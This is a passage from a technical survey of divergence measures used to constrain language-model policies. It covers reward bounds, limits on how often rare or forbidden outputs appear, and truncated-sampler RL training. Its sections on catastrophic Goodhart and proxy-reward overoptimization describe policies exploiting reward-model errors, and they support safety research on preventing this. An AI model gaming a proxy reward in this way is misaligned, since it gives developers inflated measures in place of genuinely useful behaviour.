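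In case 3, the value is infinite for any allowance δ below 0.01 and zero at 0.01, since moving the forbidden string's probability elsewhere turns the policy back into the reference. Measuring from the untruncated base makes the value finite, but it still drops abruptly to zero. The max-divergence is 33.2 bits at δ = 0, 32.2 bits at δ = 0.005, and zero at δ = 0.01. Setting δ at 1% can sound strict, but it certifies a policy that prints the password once in every hundred outputs. δ has to be smaller than the rate of the rarest escape that matters, and the coverage profile shows what would go uncounted at any given δ.

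## What each measure guarantees about reward and rare outputs

A divergence budget matters to a safety researcher because it can rule out outcomes such as a large rise in average reward or a policy that prints a password once in a hundred outputs. A KL budget rules out some of these outcomes if the reward has thin tails. Budgets on the bounded substitutes need other conditions and rule out less.

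### Average reward

The KL guarantee requires the reward $r$ to be sub-Gaussian under the reference $q$. This means that some constant σ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_q\,e^{\lambda(r-\mathbb{E}_q r)}\le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}\quad\text{for every }\lambda.$$

For a normally distributed reward, σ is the standard deviation. For a reward with range $B$, σ can be $B/2$. The proof uses an inequality that holds for any function $h$ of the output,

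$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[h]\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)+\log\mathbb{E}_q[e^h].$$

The right side minus the left side is itself a KL divergence, from the policy to the reference reweighted by $e^h$, so it cannot be negative. Setting $h=\lambda(r-\mathbb{E}_q r)$ makes the last term at most $\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by λ and choosing the best λ gives the bound that Mroueh applies to language models, with KL in nats:

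$$\mathbb{E}_\pi r-\mathbb{E}_q r\le\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)}.$$

This bound is close to the actual gain for ordinary best-of-n selection. If the reward is normal with standard deviation 1, the bound for best-of-16 is 1.92 and the actual gain is 1.77. For best-of-1,024, the bound is 3.44 and the gain is 3.25. A policy that shifts the whole normal distribution upwards attains the bound, so KL and σ alone cannot give a tighter bound. For slightly fatter "sub-gamma" tails, Mroueh adds a term proportional to KL.

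The bound is infinite if any probability falls on outputs that a truncated reference cannot produce. This is correct because the tail condition covers only outputs that the reference can produce, and a reward model could give any score to the others.

Total variation distance needs no condition on supports, but it needs a reward with a finite range $B$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi r-\mathbb{E}_q r\le B\cdot\mathrm{TV}(\pi,q).$$

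The policy moves a total probability of TV from some outputs to others. Moving one unit of probability raises the average reward by at most $B$, so the total gain is at most $B \cdot \mathrm{TV}$. Mroueh considers bounded rewards unrealistic because most reward models end in a linear layer that can produce any number.

If the reward has no finite range, TV does not limit how much the average reward can rise. Suppose the reward is normally distributed under the base with standard deviation 1, and the policy matches the base except that 1% of its outputs score 1,000. The average reward rises by 10. TV is 0.01 and the order-½ divergence is 0.0145 bits, and both would be the same if those outputs scored a million. The KL is about 5,000 nats, because a score of 1,000 is extremely rare under the base's normal distribution.

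For orders between 0 and 1, Mroueh adds another condition. The reward must be sub-Gaussian under the policy as well, with its own constant $\sigma_\pi$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi r-\mathbb{E}_q r\le\sqrt{2\big((1-\alpha)\sigma_\pi^2+\alpha\sigma_q^2\big)\,\frac{D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,q)}{\alpha}}.$$

The extra condition is the cost of tolerating escaped mass. The third distribution $R$ from the copy-protection budgets, which minimizes the total KL to the policy and the reference, makes this visible. At orders other than ½, the two KLs get different weights:

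$$(1-\alpha)\,D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,q)=\min_R\big[\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,\pi)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,q)\big].$$

By the KL bound, the average reward under $R$ differs from the reference's by at most $\sqrt{2\sigma_q^2\,\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,q)}$, and from the policy's by at most $\sqrt{2\sigma_\pi^2\,\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,\pi)}$. Adding these bounds and using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Mroueh's formula. But $R$ gives no probability to outputs that the reference cannot produce, so their rewards enter the formula only through $\sigma_\pi$.

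In case 3, where 1% of the policy's outputs are one forbidden string, suppose that string scores a large number $M$ and everything else scores close to zero. The average score rises by about $0.01M$. The smallest valid $\sigma_\pi$ is roughly $0.33M$, which makes the order-½ bound about $0.046M$. The bound is correct, but it grows with $M$, and finding $\sigma_\pi$ requires examining the policy that the budget was supposed to constrain.

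Mroueh also notes that the formula can be tighter than the KL bound when the policy's rewards vary little, and infers that training under a low-order budget may raise reward less than training under a KL budget. That inference depends on $\sigma_\pi$ staying small, which the budget does not guarantee, as the policy with the 1,000-point strings shows.

If the reward has range $B$, bounding the gain through TV is simpler. Because $\mathrm{TV}^2\le1-\rho^2$, the gain is at most $B\sqrt{1-2^{-D_{1/2}}}$, with $D_{1/2}$ in bits. For case 3 this bound is $0.1B$, ten times the bound computed directly from TV.

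### From a proxy reward to the true one

Developers optimize a proxy, usually a model trained on human preferences, and care about a true reward that they cannot cheaply measure. TV is useful here even when both rewards are unbounded, provided that their difference is bounded. If the proxy is within $e$ of the true reward on every output, the error has a range of $2e$, so its average can change by at most $2e\cdot\mathrm{TV}$. For best-of-n, Mroueh adds this to the KL bound:

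$$\text{true gain}\le\sqrt{2\sigma^2\Big(\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}\Big)}+2e\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)n^{-1/(n-1)}.$$

The same argument gives a lower limit on the gain in true reward. With a normal proxy and $e=0.5$, best-of-16 raises the proxy by 1.77 and changes the average error by at most 0.78, so the true reward rises by at least 0.99. Saturation helps here because TV never exceeds 1, so the allowance for error never exceeds $2e$, however large $n$ is.

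This assumption is strong because it requires the proxy to be accurate to within $e$ on every string, including strings unlike anything in its training data. For reinforcement learning, Mroueh instead considers a proxy that overestimates more as the policy moves away from the reference, and subtracts from the square-root bound a term proportional to a KL divergence. According to Mroueh, this explains why the true reward eventually falls in overoptimization experiments.

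### Rare outputs

To limit how often a policy produces something rare, replace each output by the answer to one question, such as "does it contain the password?" Merging outputs in this way never increases a Rényi divergence, KL or TV, a fact that goes by the name of the data-processing inequality. If the answer is yes with probability $p$ under the reference and $a$ under the policy, a KL budget of $D$ bits therefore requires

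$$a\log_2\frac ap+(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-p}\le D.$$

For small $p$ this implies $a\le(D+1)/\log_2(1/p)$. With $p=2^{-40}$ and $D=5$ bits, this bound is 15%, and solving the inequality exactly gives 14%.

The same argument limits $a$ under the other measures. Order 2 requires $a^2/p+(1-a)^2/(1-p)\le2^D$, which keeps $a$ below about $\sqrt{(2^D-1)\,p}$. Max-divergence limits $a$ to $2^Dp$, order ½ to about $1-2^{-D}$, and TV to $p+\mathrm{TV}$. The table shows the highest probability each budget permits. A policy can reach these limits by changing only the share of outputs with the rare property and keeping everything else in proportion.

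| Budget | Reference probability $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-40}$ | $2^{-300}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-divergence of 5 bits | $2^{-15}$ | $2^{-35}$ | $2^{-295}$ |
| Order 2, 5 bits | 0.5% | 5 in a million | $4\times10^{-45}$ |
| KL of 5 bits | 29% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Order ½, 5 bits | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| TV of $1-2^{-5}$ | 97% | 97% | 97% |

For order ½ and TV, an output's rarity has almost no effect on the limit. Raising the order to 0.9 lowers the limit at $2^{-40}$ to about 35%, but the limit never falls below 32%, even for an output that the reference cannot produce.

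A bound on KL divergence limits rarer outputs more tightly, but the limit tightens slowly as outputs become rarer. Guaranteeing that an output of probability $2^{-40}$ stays below one in a million requires a KL bound of about 0.00002 bits, while best-of-2 already reaches 0.28 bits. A guarantee about individual rare outputs during real selection therefore requires a higher-order measure or direct knowledge of the selection process. For example, if the process is known to be best-of-16, no output can become more than 16 times likelier.

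With a smoothed reference, the KL inequality still applies, but $p$ becomes the smoothed probability, which for a removed string is ε times its base probability. At ε = 0.01 and a budget of 5 bits, the limit on the policy's probability of writing a removed string with base probability $2^{-40}$ falls from 14% to 12%. The change is larger for common text. If truncation removed a continuation with base probability 4%, a 5-bit budget measured against the base model would let the policy write it every time, since doing so requires a KL divergence of only 4.64 bits. Measured against the smoothed reference, the same budget limits the probability to 53%.

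These limits apply only to policies that fit the budget. In case 1, the base itself is 6.64 bits from the smoothed nucleus sampler under output mixing. A budget of 5 bits rejects it, and one of 7 bits lets a removed string of base probability $2^{-40}$ reach 16%. The same 6.64 bits would allow a gain of 3.03 standard deviations in a normally distributed reward, although the policy has selected nothing. (The reward must be sub-Gaussian under the mixture, and the gain is relative to the mixture's average.)

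TV is the best choice in one setting, when the harm from an output has a fixed maximum, because a small TV then directly limits how much the expected harm can rise. If a provider replaces one sampler with another and shows that their TV over whole outputs is at most 0.001, the rate of any harm rises by at most one output in a thousand. This guarantee holds for truncated samplers and requires neither a list of harms in advance nor an assumption about tails. A KL of 0.03 bits gives a similar limit for an output of probability $2^{-40}$, but only if no probability mass falls outside the support.

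Even best-of-2 selection exceeds such a limit. Its TV of 0.25 allows the rate of harm to rise by up to 25 percentage points, so a TV guarantee suits small changes to a system much better than optimization.

### Heavy-tailed errors and stricter divergences

A small KL does not limit the average reward if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, meaning that the probability of a reward above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that in this case some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a KL as close to zero as you like.

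The construction gives probability $c/t$ to rewards above $t$, which raises the average reward by about $c$ or more. Its KL divergence from the base model is roughly $c/t$ times the log of how rare such rewards were under that model. If the base model's rewards are normally distributed, that log grows like $t^2$, so the divergence grows with $t$. If they are heavy-tailed, the log grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence approaches zero as $t$ increases. For example, if rewards above $t$ have probability $t^{-3}$ under the base model, a policy that gives probability $10^{-5}$ to rewards above a million raises the average by 15, with a KL divergence of 0.0004 bits.

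If the extreme rewards are errors in the proxy, the policy can gain all of this without being any more useful than the base. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They found the same danger in plain conditioning, where only outputs above a proxy threshold are kept. When the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold leaves average quality where it started, because it selects for large errors rather than quality. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit, provided true quality has no upper bound.

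Kwa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real reward models by sampling rewards from two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. The researchers also searched for strings with extreme rewards. If a policy wrote the best of these strings 1% of the time, it would have a KL of 13.35 nats from the chat model, almost as much as 20 bits of selection, and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about these two models, but the search covered few of the possible strings, and light-tailed rewards only suggest light-tailed errors. Bounding the reward prevents the problem but can create another, since a trading agent that learns from clipped profits, for example, has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss.

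The bounded substitutes offer no protection here, as they are even smaller than KL for the policy in the example. Protection comes from stricter measures, such as the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\Big]-1,$$

which is $e^{D_2}-1$ with the order-2 Rényi divergence in nats. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average reward can rise by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times its standard deviation under the reference. This requires a finite variance and nothing else about the tails. In the example with the $t^{-3}$ tail, $\chi^2$ is about 100 million where KL was 0.0004 bits.

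Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove finite reward guarantees for Rényi orders above one when the chance of a reward above $t$ falls like $e^{-t^\theta}$. Tails are sub-Gaussian when $\theta = 2$ and heavy when $\theta < 1$. Even with heavy tails of this form, the reward from best-of-n grows fairly slowly, at most like $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. Zhang and colleagues report that higher-order penalties kept the proxy closer to the true reward than KL did in experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on particular tokens.

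Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn chi-squared into a guarantee about the true reward. Let $c$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base, and measure both gains in standard deviations. Then

$$\text{true gain}\ge\frac1c\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The proxy is $c$ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error, and the square root is the most that optimization can raise the proxy through the error. With a correlation of 0.9 and a normal proxy, best-of-16 is guaranteed to raise the true reward by at least 0.66 standard deviations. For best-of-1,024, this lower bound is negative because $\chi^2$ grows from 7.3 to 511. The theorem also requires every output the policy can produce to be possible under the base, so with a truncated reference it fails in the same cases as KL.

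Their language model test used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base model had a true reward of 16.37, which fell to 9.16 after training without a penalty. The best chi-squared penalty reached a median of 16.94 over five seeds, and the best KL penalty reached 16.81. This gap of 0.13 is smaller than the spread of the KL runs (0.27), so it is weak evidence that chi-squared is better for chat models. The gap was much wider in a small gridworld, where chi-squared scored 9.17 and KL scored 6.86 when the penalties applied to the states and actions the agent visits.

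Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model and under an implicit KL penalty. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds an implicit chi-squared penalty with a one-line change that replaces $\log t$ with $t+\log t$, where $t$ is the ratio of policy to reference probability. If rewards have range $B$ and the penalty has weight $\beta$, the best policy under KL can make a response up to about $e^{B/\beta}$ times as likely as it is under the reference. With chi-squared added, the limit is about $1+B/\beta$.

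They trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline:

| Penalty weight β | Passes over the data | Win rate with chi-squared | Win rate with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At its usual setting, in the first row, DPO is about as good as chi-squared, but a badly chosen β or too much training does far less damage with chi-squared. This is partly because the same β is a stronger penalty under chi-squared, and Huang and colleagues did find that their policies stayed much closer to the reference in KL.

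### Bounded divergences as training penalties

When the penalty is a bounded divergence, however, the best policy can put most of its probability on a rare output with a high reward. For example, suppose a policy maximizes average reward minus β times its divergence from the reference, where every ordinary output has reward 0 and one string with reference probability $2^{-40}$ has reward $G$. With squared Hellinger distance, the penalty for giving this string probability $m$ is about $\beta(1-\sqrt{1-m})$, so the best choice is $m=1-\beta^2/4G^2$ once $G$ exceeds $\beta/2$. The table gives the string's probability under the best policy for each penalty. The chi-squared row uses half of $\chi^2$, as Huang and colleagues do.

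| Penalty | $G=2\beta$ | $G=20\beta$ | $G=40\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | $3\times10^{-12}$ | $2\times10^{-11}$ | $4\times10^{-11}$ |
| KL | $7\times10^{-12}$ | 0.04% | Almost 100% |
| Squared Hellinger | 94% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| TV | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last two rows would look the same if the reference could not produce the string at all. A bounded penalty has a maximum, so a policy should abandon the reference whenever the reward is high enough. Training may never produce such a policy in practice, because it uses only outputs that are sampled or already in the data, and a string of probability $2^{-40}$ will hardly ever appear in either.

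Experiments with bounded penalties have mostly studied diversity instead. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) extended DPO to a range of f-divergences in *Beyond Reverse KL*. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, then drew 25 responses per prompt with nucleus sampling to measure diversity. Their α is one minus the Rényi order, so α = 0.3 in their paper corresponds to order 0.7.

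| Penalty | Bounded? | Accuracy on preferences | Entropy of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | No | 67.2% | 12.25 |
| Jensen–Shannon | Yes | 66.8% | 12.31 |
| Order 0.7 | Yes | 59.8% | 12.85 |
| Order 0.5 (squared Hellinger) | Yes | 61.7% | 12.90 |
| Order 0.3 | Yes | 57.4% | 12.98 |
| KL with arguments swapped | No | 54.3% | 13.01 |

Jensen–Shannon barely reduced accuracy or increased diversity. The low orders produced more varied text but lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points. Mroueh cites the lower rewards under these penalties as support for the order-below-one bound. The pattern fits, but boundedness can't fully explain it, because the swapped KL is unbounded and did worst.

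The slope of $f$ also affects what the model learns from each pair, because this method sets a response's implied reward to β times the slope of $f$ at its probability ratio. For order ½, that slope never exceeds 2 on the scale Wang and colleagues use. With β = 0.1, which they used on film reviews, making a preferred response likelier can add at most 0.2 to its implied reward. Any further learning has to come from making rejected responses less likely. TV fails completely because its slope takes only two values, so ratios of 2 and 2,000 give the same implied reward, and Wang and colleagues left it for later work. Their theorem also assumes that the reference gives every response nonzero probability, so the experiments do not test a truncated reference.

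*APO*, or Alpha-Divergence Preference Optimization (2025), later used the same family of divergences to move between the two directions of KL. It weights each sampled output by a power of the ratio of target to policy probability. That weight is zero for outputs the target cannot produce, so training doesn't directly push the policy away from them. Their probability falls only as other outputs become more likely.

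PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, ignores further gains from a token once its probability ratio $t$ moves outside a band around 1. Since TV is half the average of $|t-1|$ under the old policy, *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) interprets this rule as a noisy estimate of TV from a single sample. A single token can give a poor estimate. With a band of 0.8 to 1.2, a token that goes from one in a million to two in a million is outside the band but changes TV by less than a millionth, while a token that falls from 0.90 to 0.75 is inside it and changes TV by 0.15.

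Some recent penalties use nonconvex functions, so they are not divergences in the sense used so far. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tests one on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the Reddit summaries and reports that it resists over-optimization better than DPO and is less likely to lower the probability of preferred responses. But without convexity, merging outputs can increase the penalty, so the two-outcome argument for rare outputs no longer applies.

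## Measurements on language models with truncated decoding

Researchers measure divergences on real truncated samplers in both text generation and reinforcement learning. In text generation, they study which sampler's text is most like human writing. In reinforcement learning, they use truncated samplers to produce training data.

### Which divergence tracks text quality

Meister and colleagues applied five decoding methods to GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and the small version of GPT-Neo. The methods were temperature, top-k, nucleus, locally typical sampling and η-sampling, which removes tokens whose probability is below a cutoff that depends on the entropy of the distribution. They tried each method at many settings and measured how far the resulting distribution diverged from human language at each token of human-written texts. As proxies for human language, they used the distribution of GPT-J,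 a model about 50 times the size of GPT-2 small, and the actual next words in the texts.

They then checked whether settings with low divergence also had high MAUVE scores. MAUVE is an automatic rating of how closely a batch of generated text resembles human text. For each setting, they generated 1,000 continuations of up to 512 tokens, each prompted with the first 35 tokens of a human text.

Here GPT-J or the human text is the policy and the truncated sampler is the reference, so KL is smoothed with the added constant of $10^{-6}$. The table gives the range of rank correlations with MAUVE across the three models. Values near −1 are best, because divergence should fall as quality rises.

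| Divergence | GPT-J as human language | Actual next words |
|---|---|---|
| TV | −0.73 to −0.77 | −0.02 to −0.18 |
| KL, policy first, smoothed | −0.33 to −0.49 | −0.42 to −0.61 |
| KL, truncated sampler first | −0.73 to −0.80 | −0.25 to −0.50 |

(Their TV omits the factor of one half and runs from 0 to 2, which does not affect ranks.)

TV predicted quality much better than smoothed KL when GPT-J stood in for human language, but much worse when the actual text was the reference. Against the actual text, TV generally fell as truncation became stronger. Meister and colleagues had no clear explanation, but one possible reason is that a long prefix hardly ever occurs twice. The reference distribution then puts all its probability on the one word that came next, and TV is one minus the sampler's probability of that word. Suppose a model gives three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and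 people use them at the same rates. The average TV is 0.54 without truncation, 0.50 if the sampler drops the rarest word, and 0.40 under greedy decoding. Minimizing this TV therefore favours greedy decoding, which often produces dull or repetitive text.

The paper's own results fit this account. Smoothed cross-entropy with the sampler as its first argument is a linear function of the same next-word probability. When it is computed against the actual words, its correlations with MAUVE match those of TV to two decimal places.

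Despite the strong correlations with GPT-J, TV is not a good way to choose a setting. TV from GPT-J rose steadily with stronger truncation, so picking the lowest value would mean not truncating at all, whereas the best MAUVE scores came at intermediate settings. The experiments also covered only English and had no human raters. Most importantly, they tested text quality and did not select outputs by a score, so the correlations are no evidence about how well TV or smoothed KL measures selection strength.

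### Comparing clusters instead of strings

MAUVE largely avoids the problem of unequal supports by sorting texts into clusters and comparing how often each sampler's texts land in each one. Pimentel and colleagues studied what this substitution does. If every string $y$ belongs to one cluster $c$, KL splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_c\,\|\,q_c)+\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid c)\big)\Big].$$

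String KL is the sum of the KL between clusters and the expected KL within clusters. The cluster method keeps only the first term. The second is never negative, so cluster KL is a lower bound on string KL. If truncation removes some strings from every cluster but empties none, only the second term is infinite.

One study compared four sizes of GPT-2, each with and without nucleus sampling, using 5,000 generated texts from each of the eight systems and 5,000 human texts. It used GPT-2 XL to turn each text into a vector and a standard algorithm to group the vectors into 500 clusters. Every divergence tested agreed better with human judgements when computed on clusters than on strings. But cluster probabilities correlated negatively with the generators' string probabilities, so the clusters do not succeed by approximating the string divergence. Cluster-based scores can also be insensitive to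 defects that any reader would notice. Human text with every "a", "an" and "the" deleted scored as closer to human writing than GPT-2 XL's output did.

Clusters don't remove zeros entirely, since a sample may leave some of them empty, so Pimentel and colleagues added one to every count to keep the divergences finite. With 5,000 texts and 500 clusters, this caps the KL at 11.2 bits, so the measured value could never reach 20 bits. It can also be far below the cap. A filter that passes one text in a million from every cluster leaves the cluster frequencies unchanged and gives a KL of zero. In case 3, where 1% of the policy's outputs are a forbidden string, the cluster KL before smoothing is only 0.017 bits if the string falls in a cluster that holds 0.2% of the reference's texts.

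### Training on truncated rollouts

In reinforcement learning, an inference engine samples outputs, called rollouts, from the current model. A reward function scores them, and a training engine updates the model to make higher-scoring rollouts more likely. The update uses the ratio of the trained model's probability to the rollout sampler's, so the trained model is the policy and the rollout sampler is the reference.

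When rollouts come from a nucleus sampler but the training engine computes probabilities over the full vocabulary, the ratio of training to sampling probability at each token equals the probability mass the sampler kept, even before the first update. If that mass is 0.99 per token, the product of the ratios over 1,000 tokens is about 0.00004. Many systems avoid this by recording the untruncated probability for both the sampler and the training engine. The ratio is then 1, as it should be for two copies of one model, but the update treats the rollouts as samples from a distribution that did not produce them. Pang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Promising Tokens for Large Language Models*, call this an unacknowledged off-policy setting, meaning that one policy learns from another's samples without a correction.

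The usual repair is to apply the rollout's mask to both models. If $S$ is the set of tokens that survived at some step, and μ is the untruncated model that generated the rollout, the shared-mask distributions are

$$\tilde\pi(v)=\frac{\pi(v)}{\pi(S)},\qquad \tilde\mu(v)=\frac{\mu(v)}{\mu(S)}\qquad\text{for } v\in S.$$

Both have the same support, so ordinary ratios and ordinary KL are finite again. What the repair leaves out follows from splitting the vocabulary into $S$ and the rest:

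$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)=\mathrm{kl}\big(\pi(S)\,\|\,\mu(S)\big)+\pi(S)\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\tilde\mu)+\pi(\bar S)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\bar S}\,\|\,\mu_{\bar S}).$$

The first term is the KL between the two models' probabilities of choosing a token inside or outside $S$. The last term compares the models on the removed tokens, $\bar S$. When both models use the same mask, only $\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\tilde\mu)$ remains. If an update lowers the model's probability inside the mask from 0.95 to 0.5 without changing the proportions within either part, the masked KL is zero and every masked ratio is 1, but at that token the untruncated KL is 1.2 bits and the TV is 0.45.

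A shared mask gives 0 bits for case 1, which is correct because masking the base produces the nucleus sampler. Case 2 has no truncation, so it keeps its usual values. The mask also gives 0 bits for case 3, because it deletes the forbidden string from the policy before the comparison. That result would be fair if the policy ran behind the same mask in deployment, but it would be a bad mistake if users could turn truncation off.

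Removed tokens get no direct gradient under a shared mask, but their probabilities can still drift because they depend on the same model weights as the other tokens. Computing a new mask for each batch of rollouts limits how long this drift can continue undetected, since the next mask will keep any removed token that has become likely.

### Stored and recomputed masks

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) already proposed a method that restricts the vocabulary during training. It takes the nucleus from a copy of the policy that is refreshed only periodically. More recent systems differ mainly in whether the trainer receives the mask used in the rollout or computes a new one.

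Like DeepSeek-V3.2, Pang and colleagues store the masks. Their method samples from the model's top $K$ tokens and reuses the same set in training. They justify this by measuring how often tokens in good solutions fall in the top $K$. For Qwen3-8B, the top 32 tokens contained 99.2% of the tokens in reference solutions to school mathematics problems, and the top 4 contained 95.3%. Their conclusion that pruning does not cap performance is too strong. If misses were independent, a 200-token solution with 95.3% coverage would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of having every token in the top 4. The model's own correct solutions are better evidence, since 99.9% of their tokens were in the top 4, but they show only what the model could already do.

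With $K=4$, adding the shared mask to GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt, had mixed but mostly positive effects on Qwen3-8B:

| Test | GRPO | GRPO with shared mask |
|---|---|---|
| Math-17k | 34.7% | 38.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 19.3% | 18.0% |
| Average of six tests | 36.2% | 37.9% |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and the evaluation sampled four answers to each, so the gain there is about four answers in 120. Raising $K$ to 32 removed most of the improvement on Math-17k. The later conference abstract of *Reinforcement Learning with Promising Tokens for Large Language Models* reports consistent gains over several random seeds and attributes them to the matched supports rather than to top-k rollouts alone.

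In NVIDIA's training library, the functions in *nemo_rl.algorithms.logits_sampling_utils* recompute the mask by applying the generation settings for top-k and top-p to the training engine's own scores. They don't accept a stored mask, and they block gradients for the filtered tokens. The recomputed mask can differ from the rollout's even when the settings are identical. If one sampled token in 10,000 fell outside the recomputed mask, 63% of 10,000-token rollouts would contain at least one token with a training probability of zero.

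Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, also let each engine compute its own mask, but they cut so little that disagreements should matter less. They use min-p with a threshold of $e^{-13}$, or about two in a million. They prune because rounding errors affect rare tokens most. If rounding changes each raw score (logit) by at most $\varepsilon$, a token's log probability changes by at most about $2\varepsilon(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability, so the bound is close to zero only for likely tokens. The errors are also biased among sampled tokens, because a rare token is more likely to be drawn when rounding has raised its probability.

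If the rollout keeps a token that the trainer drops, the ratio is zero and the whole output is removed from the update. The opposite mismatch is harder to notice because a token that the rollout drops never appears in the data. If the trainer keeps that token, its KL divergence from the rollout sampler is infinite and the reweighted estimate is biased, although the paper's theorem describes it as unbiased. The bias should be tiny at this threshold.

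The paper uses total variation distance to bound how much pruning changes the average reward. The change is at most the largest reward times the output length times the largest probability mass dropped at any step. With outputs of up to 16,384 tokens, this bound exceeds the largest reward unless every step keeps more than 99.994% of the probability. Li and colleagues say the kept mass is effectively 1 in nearly all contexts, but the bound depends on the context where pruning drops the most.

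Their code sets removed tokens' logits to −50 rather than minus infinity to avoid numerical errors. If the top logit is 20, a removed token keeps a probability of about $e^{-70}$. KL against that distribution is therefore finite, and its penalty of about 101 bits for the token depends on the engineering choice of −50.

In runs with Qwen3-14B, plain training collapsed early and the KL divergence between the two engines rose sharply. Pruning kept that divergence stable. Pruning combined with a rule that masks large mismatches beat the plain run's best AIME 2025 score by 26.55%.

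### Divergences as trust regions

Rollouts are good evidence about a policy only while the policy stays close to the sampler that produced them. A trust region limits how far the policy can move from that sampler. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) agrees with *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that PPO's limit on sampled probability ratios relies on a one-sample estimate of total variation (TV) distance.

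That estimate assumes that TV is half the average of $|\pi(v)/\mu(v)-1|$ over rollout tokens, which is false when μ is a truncated sampler and π is not. At a kept mass of 0.95, every rollout token has a ratio of 0.95 before any update, so the formula gives 0.025, half the true TV of 0.05. The other half comes from tokens that never appear in the rollouts. Averaging $\max(0,1-\pi/\mu)$ over the same rollout tokens gives the true value of 0.05. The mean ratio equals one minus the escaped mass at that step.

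*Rethinking the Trust Region* replaces PPO's ratio test with a direct limit on TV or KL. The TV version with the lowest overhead checks only the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. It treats all other tokens as one, which can lower TV but not raise it, so it can miss a large rearrangement among them. The argument for TV is strongest for rare tokens, whose probability ratios varied widely even with identical weights in both engines, while TV stayed stable. The method trained more stably than GRPO and scored higher on AIME 2024 with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

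The theory behind it does not extend usefully to unmatched truncation. One of its guarantees takes the estimated improvement and subtracts four times the largest reward multiplied by the sum of per-token TVs along the rollout. If a nucleus sampler keeps 0.99 of the mass at each of 1,000 tokens, that sum is 10 before training changes the model, so the guarantee subtracts 40 times the largest reward.

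Other papers keep the idea but change the rule. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against using one threshold at every position. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) notes that divergence tests still use the sampled ratio to decide whether an update moves the policy further away, and uses the divergence for that decision too. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) replaces the hard cutoff with a smooth penalty. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) starts from the Jensen–Shannon divergence and ends up limiting the variance of the ratio.

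None of these six papers builds its trust region on Hellinger distance, but doing so would make little difference for small updates with matching supports, because KL, Jensen–Shannon and squared Hellinger are then all proportional to the variance of the probability ratio. This proportionality fails when truncation leaves the supports unmatched. For example, if the ratio is 0.95 at every rollout token, its variance is zero even though the distributions differ.

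### Dropping whole rollouts

Limiting the divergence at each token separately may not be enough, because one early change can alter everything after it. In their work on long outputs, Li and colleagues propose Trust Region Masking, which discards a whole rollout if the KL at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. The KL stays finite when only the rollouts are truncated, because the rollout sampler is its first argument.

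For 4,096 tokens and a largest per-token KL of 0.0001 nats, the paper reduces the bound on the error in estimated improvement from 1,677 to 35, and to 8.2 if the KL of the whole output is at most 0.01. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so even 8.2 is too loose to be a useful guarantee. The experiments on Qwen3-8B used a threshold of 0.05, at which the bound from the per-token KL alone is about 2,600. Rollout masking still kept training stable with a limit of 0.05 on the largest KL or 0.001 on the average, while ordinary PPO clipping collapsed. When both limits were doubled, training was stable only if they were applied together.

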